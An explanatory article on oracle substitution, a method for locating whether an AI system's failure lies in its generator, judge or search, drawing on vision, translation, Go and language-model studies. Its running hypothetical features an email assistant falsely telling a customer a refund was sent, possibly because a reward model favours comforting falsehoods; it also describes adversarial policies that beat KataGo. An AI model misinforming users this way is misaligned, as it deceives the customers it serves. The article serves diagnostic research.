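# Oracle substitution: testing whether an AI system's misbehaviour comes from generation, judgment or search

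## What is an oracle substitution, and what does it test?

Oracle substitution tests which part of an AI system is responsible for a failure. A researcher replaces one part with an oracle, a stand-in whose output counts as correct, then runs the system again with the other parts unchanged. If the failure disappears, the original part was at least partly at fault. The method works on self-driving cars and image captioning, and it suits a design now common with language models, in which a system writes several candidate answers, scores them and returns the one with the highest score.

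Suppose a shop uses such an assistant to answer its customers' email. For each message, a language model drafts sixteen replies. A second model, called a reward model, is trained to predict how highly people will rate a reply. It scores every draft, and the assistant sends the one with the highest score. The language model is the generator, which proposes candidates. The reward model is the judge, which scores or compares them. Search is the procedure that decides which candidates to look at and returns the one the judge scores highest. Here the search is just drawing sixteen drafts and taking the top one, which is called best-of-n sampling. Other systems use more elaborate searches. For example, Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, pair candidates in a knockout tournament, with a panel of language models voting on every match.

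Suppose the assistant tells a customer that a refund has gone out when it has not. The language model may be unable to write an honest reply. It may have written one that the reward model scored below the false one. Or honest replies may be so rare that none appeared among the sixteen drafts. The customer sees the same reply in every case, but each case needs a different fix. Improving the language model, for example, won't help if the reward model still rejects its honest drafts.

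### The counterfactual, and how it differs from ablation

An oracle substitution tests whether a failure would remain if the substituted part were right. In *A general framework for blaming in component-based systems*, Gössler and Le Métayer (2015) ask almost the same question about safety-critical embedded systems, where the answer can bear on which supplier is liable. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) summarises that line of work as treating a set of faulty components as a necessary cause of a violation if the violation would disappear once those components followed their specifications.

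Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, describes a version that engineers can carry out by hand. In his example, a cat detector crops a photograph around the cat, and a breed classifier then decides whether the cat is Siamese. When the program gets a picture wrong, the engineer draws the crop by hand and runs the classifier again. If the answer is still wrong, the classifier is at fault; if it is now right, the detector is. Looking at the bad crop would not be enough to identify the faulty component, because a skilled person might still have recognised the breed from it.

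Ablation, the more familiar experiment, removes a part and measures how much worse the system gets. Ng's lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, use substitution to explain the gap between a system's present performance and perfection, and ablation to explain the gap between a poor baseline and present performance. In an invented face-recognition system that is right 85% of the time, perfect background removal raises accuracy to 85.1%, and adding perfect face detection raises it to 91%, so face detection is the better part to work on. In a spam filter, removing the added features one by one lowers accuracy from 99.9% to 94%, which measures what those features contributed but not what better ones could add. Removing the reward model from the email assistant would likewise measure how much it helps on average, but not whether a better one would have stopped the false message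 about the refund.

*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) makes the same distinction when it replaces parts of a simulated investment agent with perfect counterparts and measures recovery. For a system that either fails or does not, recovery is the share of failures that disappear after the substitution. Zero recovery does not rule out a fault in the replaced part, since a later part may not use the corrected output, so Alzahrani records such results as unresolved.

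### What can serve as an oracle

Ground truth is the safest choice of oracle. *Beyond Localization* (2026) gave three code-repair systems the true location of each bug in SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs from real software projects. All three improved but still fixed only 39% to 43% of the bugs, so most failures must have had some further cause. Ground truth can also replace a judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported how often at least one of k programs passed a problem's tests. They pointed out that this is the score the model would get if an oracle that knew the tests picked the best of the k. Coverage, the share of prompts with at least one acceptable candidate, is therefore already the result of a substitution, because it combines the real generator with a perfect judge.

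People can act as the oracle when no ground truth exists. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, paid online workers to correct the output of each part of an image-captioning system, then ran the remaining parts on the corrected output. A stronger language model can do the same work faster, but it may share the weaknesses of the model it replaces.

For search, the oracle is often an exact algorithm that examines every option. Guan and Du used one on a chess task with eight candidates per problem. At least one candidate was correct on 80% of the problems, and their knockout tournament selected a correct one on 70%. Having the same panel vote on all 28 possible matches raised this to 75.7%, recovering more than half of the ten-point gap. Some of that gain may come from fewer errors of judgment, because playing every match also averages out some of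 the panel's mistakes.

The easiest oracle to set up is the same model under a different prompt, such as the email assistant's own language model with an instruction to state only what the order record confirms. If the false message disappears, the model was already able to avoid it.

An oracle need not supply the correct answer. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing self-driving software in simulation, replaces the perception module's output with the true positions of objects from the simulator. A planner has no single correct path, so *MoDitector* replaces its output with immediate braking. The planning substitution repaired 100% of the relevant failures, compared with 89.2% for perception. But immediate braking prevents many crashes whatever their cause, so the 100% repair rate is weaker evidence against the planner than it seems.

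The practice has no settled name. Ng calls it error analysis by parts, Nushi and colleagues call it troubleshooting, and Alzahrani refers to oracle-replacement interventions. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting users' decisions, uses the term "oracle experiments", and Guan and Du sort their errors under the heading "failure analysis".

### Sorting failures into judgment, search and generation

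For a system with a generator, a judge and a search, these substitutions yield a decision rule. The first step is to check the candidates the system actually drew. If one was acceptable and the system returned something else, judgment failed. (In a tournament, the bracket may also have contributed, as the chess result shows; in best-of-n sampling, the top score always wins, so the failure is the judge's alone.) If none was acceptable, the next step is to draw many more candidates from the same generator. If an acceptable one turns up and the real judge would choose it, search failed. If one turns up but the judge passes it over, both search and judgment need repair, and the failure counts as joint. If no practical number of draws produces one, generation failed.

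In an invented example, the email assistant draws 16 drafts for each of 100 messages, and 40 of the replies it sends are unacceptable. For each of these failures where none of the 16 drafts was acceptable, the researcher then draws 256 drafts.

| Where an acceptable draft appears | Does the real judge pick it? | Failures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 16 | No | 22 | Judgment |
| Only among the 256 | Yes | 6 | Search |
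| Only among the 256 | No | 4 | Joint |
| Nowhere | – | 8 | Generation |

A perfect judge working on the original drafts would repair 22 of the 40 failures (55%). A larger search with the real judge would repair 6 of the 18 messages that had no acceptable draft, or 15% of all failures. Both changes together would repair 32, and the four repairs beyond the sum of the separate results are an interaction. A real experiment would also have to rerun the 60 messages that went well, since a pool of 256 drafts contains more bad drafts that might score highly.

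Coverage at 16 drafts is 82%, counting the 60 good replies and the 22 that the judge discarded. The selection gap, which is coverage minus actual success, is 22 percentage points. Success also equals the chance that an acceptable candidate exists times the chance that the system picks one when it does, which here is 82% times 73%. *GRACE* (2026), a system that answers questions about data tables, provides a real example. Over 263 decisions, a correct candidate was present 77.6% of the time and the selector chose it in 86.3% of those cases, which gives 66.9% correct. A random pick from the same pools would have scored 62.9%, so the selection rate was high largely because of pools in which most candidates were already correct.

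Some correct answers are lost between generation and selection. *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) describes answers whose form makes them unusable to the selector, for instance because the benchmark's parser cannot read them. The decision rule would count these as failures of judgment, although reformatting the answers might fix them.

Whether a failure counts as one of search or generation depends on how many tries the model gets. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analyses a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 128 mathematics problems. The model solves 27% of them on an average try. Within ten tries it solves 61%, rather than the 96% expected if all the problems were equally hard, because it almost never solves 44 of them. With enough further tries, it solves 98%. More than a third of the problems would therefore count as generation failures at ten tries but not at the larger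 number. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) found that correct programs were still missing after heavy sampling. On BigCodeBench, another such set, the main obstacle was that the tests the model wrote for itself could not distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones.

Published labels often don't show this dependence. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, Guan and Du report that Gemini-3.1-Pro produced no correct candidate in 34.4% of cases, and that their tournament failed to select an available correct candidate in 6.5%. They call the larger group generator-limited, but it may well include failures of search, since there were only 16 candidates per problem. All of these results for mathematics and code concern accuracy, not misbehaviour.

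### The two ways a judge can err

A judge that accepts or rejects candidates has two error rates, and they do different damage. Its true-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of unacceptable outputs that it accepts. Iyengar works out the consequences for a system that draws N independent candidates and returns one at random from those the judge accepts. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. The judge then accepts any given candidate with probability s = tp + f(1 − p), and the system returns a correct answer with probability

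(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The right-hand factor is the chance that the judge accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The left-hand factor is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and it stays the same however many draws are made. If a generator is right 20% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, sixteen draws give 97% coverage, but success can never exceed 69%. A stricter judge that accepts only half of the correct answers and 1% of the wrong ones raises that ceiling to 93%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) explain in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that drawing again can make up for wrongly rejected answers but doesn't help a system tell a wrongly accepted answer from a right one.

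### Alignment failure and inability

Knowing which part of a system failed does not tell us whether the system was misaligned or merely incompetent. Chen and colleagues gave an early statement of this distinction, which matters for safety. Informally, they call a system misaligned if we want it to do some task and it is "capable" of the task but "chooses" not to do it (the quotation marks are theirs). A system that lacks the ability is incompetent. Their appendix makes the distinction testable. A model counts as capable if prompting, a little fine-tuning or a similar technique can bring the ability out without adding it. It is misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, even though it is capable of producing A and of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. They offered these as sufficient conditions and said that no satisfactory formal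 definition yet existed.

Chen and colleagues in effect substituted the same model under a different prompt. Before each of 158 programming problems, they placed three worked examples that were either all correct or all subtly wrong. Codex wrote worse code after the faulty examples, and the gap grew with the size of the model. An explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Since the same model did better after correct examples, lack of skill can't explain all the extra bugs. The rest of their argument is less secure, because they assumed without testing that Codex could easily learn to detect the instruction. The faulty examples might also have disrupted the model, which would be a failure of robustness. They thought this unlikely because the public code in its training data contains plenty of similar mistakes.

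Substitution provides the evidence about ability that such a definition requires. In 22 of the email assistant's 40 failures, the generator had already written an acceptable reply, so it was able to do the task, which points to the judge. The reward model may favour comforting falsehoods because human raters did, or it may not see the order record and so be unable to detect the falsehood. Giving the same reward model the record would help to separate these explanations. For the 8 messages with no acceptable draft, the next step is to change the generator's prompt, since training may have suppressed an honest reply that the model can still write.

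Finding one good candidate in a pool is weak evidence of ability when the answer is easy to guess. Sixteen random guesses at a question with four options include the right answer 99% of the time. A direct test of understanding is better where one is possible. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) first checked whether eleven models understood an update to their situation, then interpreted their failure to act on it. Ten passed every check, which suggests that their failures came from a policy that overrode what they understood. The eleventh, Llama-3.1-8B, passed 59% of them, and the paper treats its failures separately as a limit of capability.

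Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, make a different distinction, between errors that a model makes consistently and errors that vary from one run to the next. A false refund message in all 256 drafts would suggest a settled tendency, while a false message in three of sixteen drafts would suggest something closer to an accident. They found that the share of error that varies between runs grows as models reason and act for longer. Where that holds, more of the failures on long tasks should be fixable with another attempt and a good judge.

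## What was learned when people stood in for parts of a machine?

Much of the practice of oracle substitution comes from computer vision, where researchers in the 2010s paid people to do the work of individual components. They wanted to know which component to improve next, so they measured accuracy rather than misbehaviour. But their experiments also show how replacing one component affects the rest of a system, which matters when diagnosing any failure.

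In *Human-Debugging of Machines*, Parikh and Zitnick (2011) named the approach human-debugging and set the rule that the person must receive the same information as the component they replace. Suppose a person picks among the email assistant's drafts with the shop's order record open, but the reward model never sees that record. If the person does better, the reason may be the record rather than better judgment.

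The rule is hard to follow in vision, because a component's input is often a long list of numbers. Parikh and Zitnick turned lists of 32 numbers into pictures that people could compare. On one task, people scored 34% when the numbers were shown as coloured bars and 50% with a heat map, so the apparent skill of the human stand-in depended partly on the display.

### The weakest link in a person detector

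In *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors* (2011), the same two researchers tested the separate stages of a program that finds people in photographs. The program extracts visual features such as edges, looks for body parts, checks whether the parts are arranged like a person, and removes duplicate detections. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, took over various combinations of these stages.

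To replace part detection, workers labelled small patches cut from many photographs and shuffled so that they could not use the surroundings as a clue. Ten workers labelled each patch as a head, torso, arm, hand, leg, foot, some other part of a person, or no person. To replace the check on arrangement, workers saw only a coloured map of the detected parts, with heads in red and torsos in blue, and decided whether a section of it contained a person. To replace the last stage, they drew a box around each person in a whole image or map. Seeing the whole image or map also let them use context, so the substitution covered more than removing duplicates.

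Parikh and Zitnick used 50 photographs from the INRIA collection and 100 from the harder PASCAL collection. On the PASCAL photographs, the all-machine detector had an average precision of 0.46, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a higher score means finding more of the people with fewer false alarms. Having people detect the parts instead raised the score by as much as 0.24, depending on whether people or machines did the other stages. Having people remove duplicates, with context, raised it by up to 0.15. Having people judge how the parts were arranged made no consistent difference. Parikh and Zitnick concluded that part detection was the weakest stage.

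They regarded these gains as lower bounds, since Mechanical Turk workers can be distracted and careless. They also warned that the stages depend on one another, because a good model of arrangement might help more when the part detector is worse. In one example, the machine's model of arrangement failed even with nearly perfect human part labels, because nobody had asked the workers to tell left limbs from right ones, so the fault lay in what one stage passed to the next. People who looked at whole colour or greyscale photographs beat every mixture of people and machine. Some of the machine's shortfall may therefore have come from the division into stages, which replacing a single stage cannot reveal.

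### Less accurate labels, better results

*Analyzing Semantic Segmentation Using Hybrid Human-Machine CRFs* (Mottaghi, Fidler and colleagues, 2013) studied a system that labels each region of an image as, for example, grass, cow or car. The system combines evidence from several components, including the look of each region, the objects detected and the type of scene, to choose the labelling that fits best overall. The researchers replaced components with people, more than 500 of whom completed about 300,000 small tasks, and retrained the system's weighting of its components after each replacement.

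People recognised the type of scene more accurately than the machine (90.4% against 81.8%), but using their answers barely changed the final labels. People labelled small regions less accurately than the machine (72.2% against 77.4%), yet using their labels raised the accuracy of the whole system from 77.2% to 82.3%.

The explanation is that people and the machine made different kinds of mistake. The machine used a wide window around each region and confused things that appear side by side, such as birds and grass. People saw only the region itself and confused things that look alike, such as cars and boats. The machine was still labelling the larger regions, so the system now combined labels from two sources with different weaknesses. When people took over the larger regions as well, they labelled them more accurately than the machine had (84.3% against 79.6%), but the whole system's accuracy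 fell back to 78.9%. Mottaghi and colleagues then gave the machine a second classifier that used smaller windows, and the all-machine system improved to 79.6%.

*Human-Machine CRFs for Identifying Bottlenecks in Holistic Scene Understanding* (2014), an extended version of the study by Mottaghi and colleagues, reports a trial in which people saw everything the machine saw and reached 99.2%. They were probably understanding the whole scene instead of labelling one region, so the researchers narrowed their view. The figure of 72.2% therefore doesn't mean that people see worse than the machine. How much a stand-in sees can change which component the experiment replaces.

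### Repairing an image captioner

Nushi and colleagues had online workers repair an image captioner that is much closer in design to a language-model assistant. A visual detector lists the objects and activities in an image, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A language model, which has no access to the image, turns the list into its 500 most likely captions. A reranker then compares the captions with the image and returns the one with the highest score. The detector and the language model together act as the generator, and the reranker is the judge.

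Crowdworkers first rated the system's captions for 1,000 images on a scale from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most raters gave it a 4 or a 5. After each repair, workers rated the new captions the same way.

| Component repaired | What the workers did | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | Added and removed objects and activities | 68.0% | 10.2 |
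| Language model | Removed captions that were not fluent or made no sense | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | Chose the best of ten captions | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | All of these repairs, in order | 86.9% | 29.1 |

Contrary to the system designers' expectation, the detector did not matter more than the reranker. In a common error, the reranker chose a caption containing a word that the detector had scored low. In one example, the detector gave "blender" a score of only 0.57 for an image with no blender, the language model built a caption around the word, and the reranker picked that caption. All three components contributed to the error, and the final caption alone would not show how much each contributed.

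Workers could delete bad captions but could not write better ones, and they checked only captions that had reached the reranker's top ten. Many captions with language errors also had other faults. The small gain from the language model, 1.5 points, therefore measures the value of filtering captions and is weak evidence of what a much better caption writer would have achieved.

The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, while the joint repair gained 29.1. The interaction is only 1.6 points, but it combines two opposite effects, which could both be large and nearly cancel. An image that either of two repairs would fix is counted twice in the sum, and an image that needs both is not counted at all. The 1.6 points could also be due to chance, since with 1,000 images each percentage has a standard error of between 1 and 1.6 points. The published comparison covers each repair alone and all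 three together, but not the pairs, which are needed for factorial designs and Shapley values (both discussed later).

Even perfect reranking could have satisfied people on only about 80.8% of the images, because for the other 19.2% most workers found that none of the ten captions suited the image well. The human rerankers reached 73.6%. Choosing and rating were separate tasks, and people may have disagreed about what was good enough.

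The reranker may be responsible for some of the 19.2%. The real reranker had picked those ten captions out of 500, and a good one may have ranked eleventh or lower. Nushi and colleagues say that reranking alone cannot repair these failures, but that is certain only for the ten captions the workers saw. Workers would have had to read the other 490 to tell whether the system never wrote a good caption or the reranker discarded one.

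### When a correct repair makes the result worse

Repairing the detector's list of objects raised satisfaction from 57.8% to 69.1%. Repairing its list of activities lowered it slightly, to 57.1%, and repairing both lists gave 68.0%, less than repairing the objects alone. The activity list had less room for improvement, since 80% of its activities were right compared with 44% of the objects, but that would explain only a small gain, not a loss.

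Nushi and colleagues traced the loss to the language model, which often could not build a sensible caption from the corrected activities and produced, for example, "A woman holding an office". In another example, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Once the computer was removed from the list, the language model gave a low probability to a bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person, which was further from the truth than the original caption. The drop of 0.7 points amounts to only seven images and could be chance, but the examples show that a part that has adapted to the usual errors of an earlier part may handle correct input badly. A substitution that makes results worse therefore doesn't prove that the original part was sound.

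Retraining the later parts to adapt to the better input doesn't always solve this, as Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail*. They improved the part of a driving system that estimates depth from a pair of cameras, reducing its average error from 1.28 to 1.21, and retrained the car detector that uses its output. The car detector's average precision still fell from 39.9 to 38.8 on a scale of 100. The new depth model was better at close range but worse at long range, and most cars are far away. One pedestrian detector's average precision fell further, from 34.4 to 27.6, although the test covered only people within 20 metres, where the depth estimates had improved. Wu and colleagues think noisier data on distant pedestrians disrupted its training. When they trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the better depth model helped.

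They also tested the same car detector with the true depth data as an oracle, and it reached 68.1. So a perfect depth component would have helped a great deal, even though a slightly better one did harm. An oracle substitution estimates the gain from a perfect part, but a partial improvement may not bring a proportionate share of that gain.

### Which conditions hold for language models

Nushi and colleagues say their method requires a system made of separate components with clear inputs and outputs, and people must be able to understand what passes between the components. In practice, the method also needed cheap labour. Workers earned between one and five cents per task, and the most expensive set of repairs cost $1,850, including the ratings.

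Systems built from several language models usually meet the first two conditions, because their parts exchange text. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), an account of a year of running such systems for businesses, reports that teams could swap one model, keep the others fixed and isolate the effect. In a single model, by contrast, end-to-end training optimises the internal steps together, so changing one disturbs the others in ways that are hard to predict, as *Beyond Monolithic Models* (2026) explains. If a model drafts, checks and revises an answer internally, a person has no obvious place to step in.

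When the parts do exchange text, the old experiments are easy to adapt. In another test of capability, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, 2026) gave web-browsing agents plans based on experts' annotations of 104 tasks. The best of three models still completed only 36.4% of the tasks, which suggests that the agents had trouble carrying out plans rather than making them.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, nearly repeated the reranker experiment. Their system generated 4,000 research ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and used a language model to rank the rest. In one condition, the first author chose the ideas instead. Only 17 of the 49 choices matched the model's, and blind reviewers gave the human's choices an average overall score of 5.34 out of 10, against 4.85 for the model's. This suggests that the judge was discarding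 some of the generator's better ideas. The evidence is modest, though, because one person made all the choices and the reviewers agreed with one another only a little more often than chance.

People can also read an output without being able to judge it. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out ideas written by people or by a language model. Reviewers of the finished projects lowered the overall scores of the model's ideas by about 2.0 points on average, and those of the human ideas by 0.6. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the work, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 per idea. That is more than Nushi and colleagues paid for their whole set of repairs.

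Human labour is now a serious constraint on this kind of substitution, because many tasks given to language models require experts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) drew on more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, which took 2,529 hours in total. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so even an expensive stand-in may not be reliable enough to count as an oracle. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in designing experiments, researchers paid each of 24 experts to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting.

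Ordinary crowdworkers can still make simple judgments, such as whether a short email is polite, but they may not be doing the judging themselves, so a researcher who hires them to replace a language model may end up replacing it with another one. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers and found that 44% had noticed language-model use in their crowdsourced data. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on two platforms, with about 50 people on each. Its detection methods flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic research, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, where all three vision studies recruited their workers.

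## How can a failure of search be told from a failure of scoring?

A researcher can often improve a system's search without hiring anyone, by using an exact algorithm or more computing power. Whether that helps depends on which of two errors the system made. In a search error, the search missed an output with a higher score than the one it returned. In a model error, the scoring gives a bad output the highest score, so even a perfect search would return it. These terms are common in machine translation, where one model both proposes translations and scores them by their probability. A model error there is a failure of judgment, even though the same network also generates the translations.

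Search and scoring can both fail on the same input. If the highest-scoring output is bad and the search misses it, the user may be better off.

### Why an n-best list tests only ranking

Translation systems commonly use beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only the few highest-scoring ones at each step. It produces an n-best list of finished translations, ranked by score. Having a person pick the best translation from this list tests the ranking but not the search. If the person finds a good translation in fourth place, the ranking was at fault, since the search had found that translation. If the list contains no good translation, the person can't tell whether the search discarded one halfway or the model gave all the good ones low scores.

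### Exact search in translation

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, gave what they believed was the first exact count of search errors in neural machine translation. Checking every translation is impossible. With a typical vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are more possible translations of 20 pieces or fewer than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the way the model computes its score makes it safe to skip most of them. For a source sentence x and a translation y made up of the words y₁, y₂ and so on, the score is

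log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log P(end | y, x).

Every probability is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and each added word lowers the total score. A partial translation that already scores below a finished one therefore can't overtake it as more words are added.

The algorithm first runs an ordinary beam search and records the score of the result as the one to beat. It then searches depth-first, extending one partial translation as far as it can before going back to try another. It drops any partial translation that scores below the record, along with every translation that begins with it. For example, if the record is −8, it drops a three-word opening that scores −8.5. Whenever it finds a finished translation that beats the record, it raises the record, which lets it drop more. When nothing is left to extend, the translation that holds the record has the highest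 score of all possible translations.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran this on 2,169 English sentences for translation into German. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matches a human translation.

| Search method | BLEU | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (keeps one partial translation) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
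| Beam search (keeps ten) | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's highest-scoring translation was an empty one. Long translations score lower because the model multiplies together the probabilities of all their words. If it gives each of 20 words a probability of 60%, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.004%, so an empty translation with a probability of only 0.01% scores higher. Beam search usually discarded the empty translation early, so its search errors had been hiding a serious fault in the score.

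Stahlberg and Byrne then tried to repair the score. Banning translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence only partly helped, since exact search then often returned translations less than half as long as the source. Dividing each score by the length of the translation worked better. On about half of the test sentences, it raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4. But beam search without that correction scored 37.0 on the same sentences, so even after correcting for length, the model's highest-scoring translations were no better than the ones beam search had found through search errors.

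The original search was still faulty. Perfecting it did harm only because the score was wrong.

### A model error without any mistake in learning

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfectly trained model can show "model error", although the term suggests that the model learned badly. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten bad outputs, such as an empty page. Each bad output is then far more probable than any single good abstract, because the good ones split their probability 2¹⁰⁰ ways. A perfect model would reproduce these probabilities, so a search for the most probable output would return a bad one. Sampling at random from the same model would produce a bad one only about once in a trillion tries.

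In such a case, more training on the same data would not help, because the fault lies in treating the most probable output as the best one. Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a general language model, and found that the empty output scored highest for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. Removing one bad output can reveal another. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that when exact search on LLaMA-7B could not return an empty output, 17.2% of the highest-scoring outputs were a LaTeX command that closes a block of code.

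### Tasks with one right answer

Exact search does not always expose a fault like this. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) tested models that produce grammatical forms of words, such as the genitive plural of the German *Bruder* ("brother"), in 90 languages. With a Transformer, the type of network Stahlberg and Byrne used, the empty output never scored highest. Greedy search missed the highest-scoring form less than 1% of the time and was 90.34% accurate, against 90.37% for exact search. Since exact search made nearly all the same mistakes, those mistakes were model errors.

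Forster and colleagues suggested two explanations for the difference from translation. A word usually has one correct form, whereas a sentence has many good translations. Models may also need far more training data for translation than they get. In a second type of model, the researchers did find more empty outputs where data was scarce. For Zarma, a language with 56 training examples, the empty output scored highest 81% of the time.

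Later evidence supports the first explanation. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, used the same network design for translation and for grammar correction, a task with fewer acceptable answers. Beam search made no search errors in grammar correction once it kept more than ten candidates, but in translation it still missed the highest-scoring output for over 20% of sentences when it kept 500. Sentences whose human translations varied more also tended to cause more search errors, although the correlation was weak (0.24). An email reply has many acceptable wordings, so a search for the most probable reply could easily miss it, as in translation.

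### A cheaper test: score the correct answer

Exact search is often impractical, but a researcher who knows a correct answer can compare its score with the score of the system's answer. Ng calls this the Optimization Verification test. In his example, a speech recogniser transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". If the correct sentence has the higher score, the search missed it; otherwise, the scoring is at fault. If 95% of a system's mistakes come from scoring, a better search can remove only the other 5% or so.

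The comparison answer only has to be better than the system's own. For a program that lands a helicopter, Ng compares the reward for the program's landing with the reward for a human pilot's smoother landing. If the human's landing gets a lower reward, the reward function needs to be improved.

For the email assistant, a person could write an honest reply to the customer whose refund has not gone out and have the reward model score it. If it scores below the false reply the assistant sent, drawing more drafts will not get that honest reply sent. If it scores higher, the reward model can rank an honest reply above the false one in this case, but the language model may still be unable to write such a reply.

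*Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a model that solves integrals. A failure at k means that none of the top k candidates from beam search is correct. Unresolved@k is the share of these failures in which the known correct answer scores lower than all k candidates, so even a perfect search would leave it out of the top k. Unresolved@1 was 91.6% and Unresolved@10 was 65.2%, so most failures came from scoring.

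On a set of simpler integrals, the researchers increased the beam to 500 candidates. When none of the 500 was correct, the top candidate still had an average probability of about 94%, and all 500 together had more than 99.4%, so any correct answer outside the list could have had only a tiny probability. For one type of integral, checking all 500 candidates reduced failures from about 30% to 3%. The model had ranked the right answers near the bottom of the list, and checking recovered them only because a computer algebra program, independent of the model, could recognise a correct answer by differentiating it.

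Comparing the correct answer's score with the returned answer's can mislead in both directions. An integral can take many equivalent forms, and a low score for one form does not rule out a high score for another, so Unresolved@k may overstate how often scoring is at fault. And when the correct answer outscores the returned one, a third, worse answer may outscore both. In translation, a good human version could score higher than beam search's output but lower than the empty translation, and only exact search would reveal this.

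### More search in Go

Exact search is infeasible in Go, but researchers can increase the search budget a thousandfold and see whether a failure persists. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning. A tree search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the search budget in visits, roughly the number of positions the search examines before each move.

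In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but its moves lead KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which the opponent then captures. It won every game when KataGo played without search and 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. At one million visits it won 82%, and at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, 72%. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the overall decline is clear.

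KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning suggest a scoring fault. In games it lost, the estimate was typically above 99% for most of the game and often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Since the same network also suggests moves, move generation may have the same fault.

KataGo's developers then added ring-shaped positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a new attack of the same kind, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. They also put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, and it still lost 42% of games to the final attacker at the same number of visits. A different attack, which gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, won 91% at 512 visits but became less effective with more search.

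A failure that fades with more search may still have begun with a bad score. A deeper search can reach positions that the network scores correctly, which makes up for its mistakes about earlier ones. All of these experiments concern robustness against an opponent rather than misalignment, since KataGo was playing to win and failed.

### Judges of controlled accuracy

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) tested language models by keeping the generator fixed and varying both the search and the judge. The tasks were database queries and school mathematics, so the results concern accuracy. The simplest search method was best-of-n sampling with five complete answers. Another method revised its best answer for up to ten rounds. Tree search built an answer step by step, completing each partial answer several ways to estimate its worth.

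The judge was an oracle that the researchers deliberately made unreliable. It computed a true score s by comparing a program's result with the correct one, then reported s with a chosen probability and 1 − s otherwise. When at most 80% of its reported scores were true, tree search did worse than both repeated revision and picking the best of five. At 90%, tree search began to beat them. Repeated revision usually gave no clear advantage over picking the best of five until the judge was perfect.

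Real judges were mostly not accurate enough. On the two sets of database queries, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct program above a wrong one in about 76% of pairs, compared with 94% for mathematics. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 90% threshold, which is the share of individual scores left uncorrupted. The artificial errors were also random, while a real judge may make the same mistake about every similar answer. With real judges, tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the simpler methods, with almost no improvement in results.

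Tests with the perfect judge also showed a weakness in tree search. On the harder set of queries, repeated revision solved 25 problems that tree search did not. In 12 of them, tree search had picked the wrong partial answer from several with equal scores. Before tree search finds a correct program, every step can score zero, and then even a perfect judge of finished answers doesn't help it choose between steps.

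### When scores guide the search

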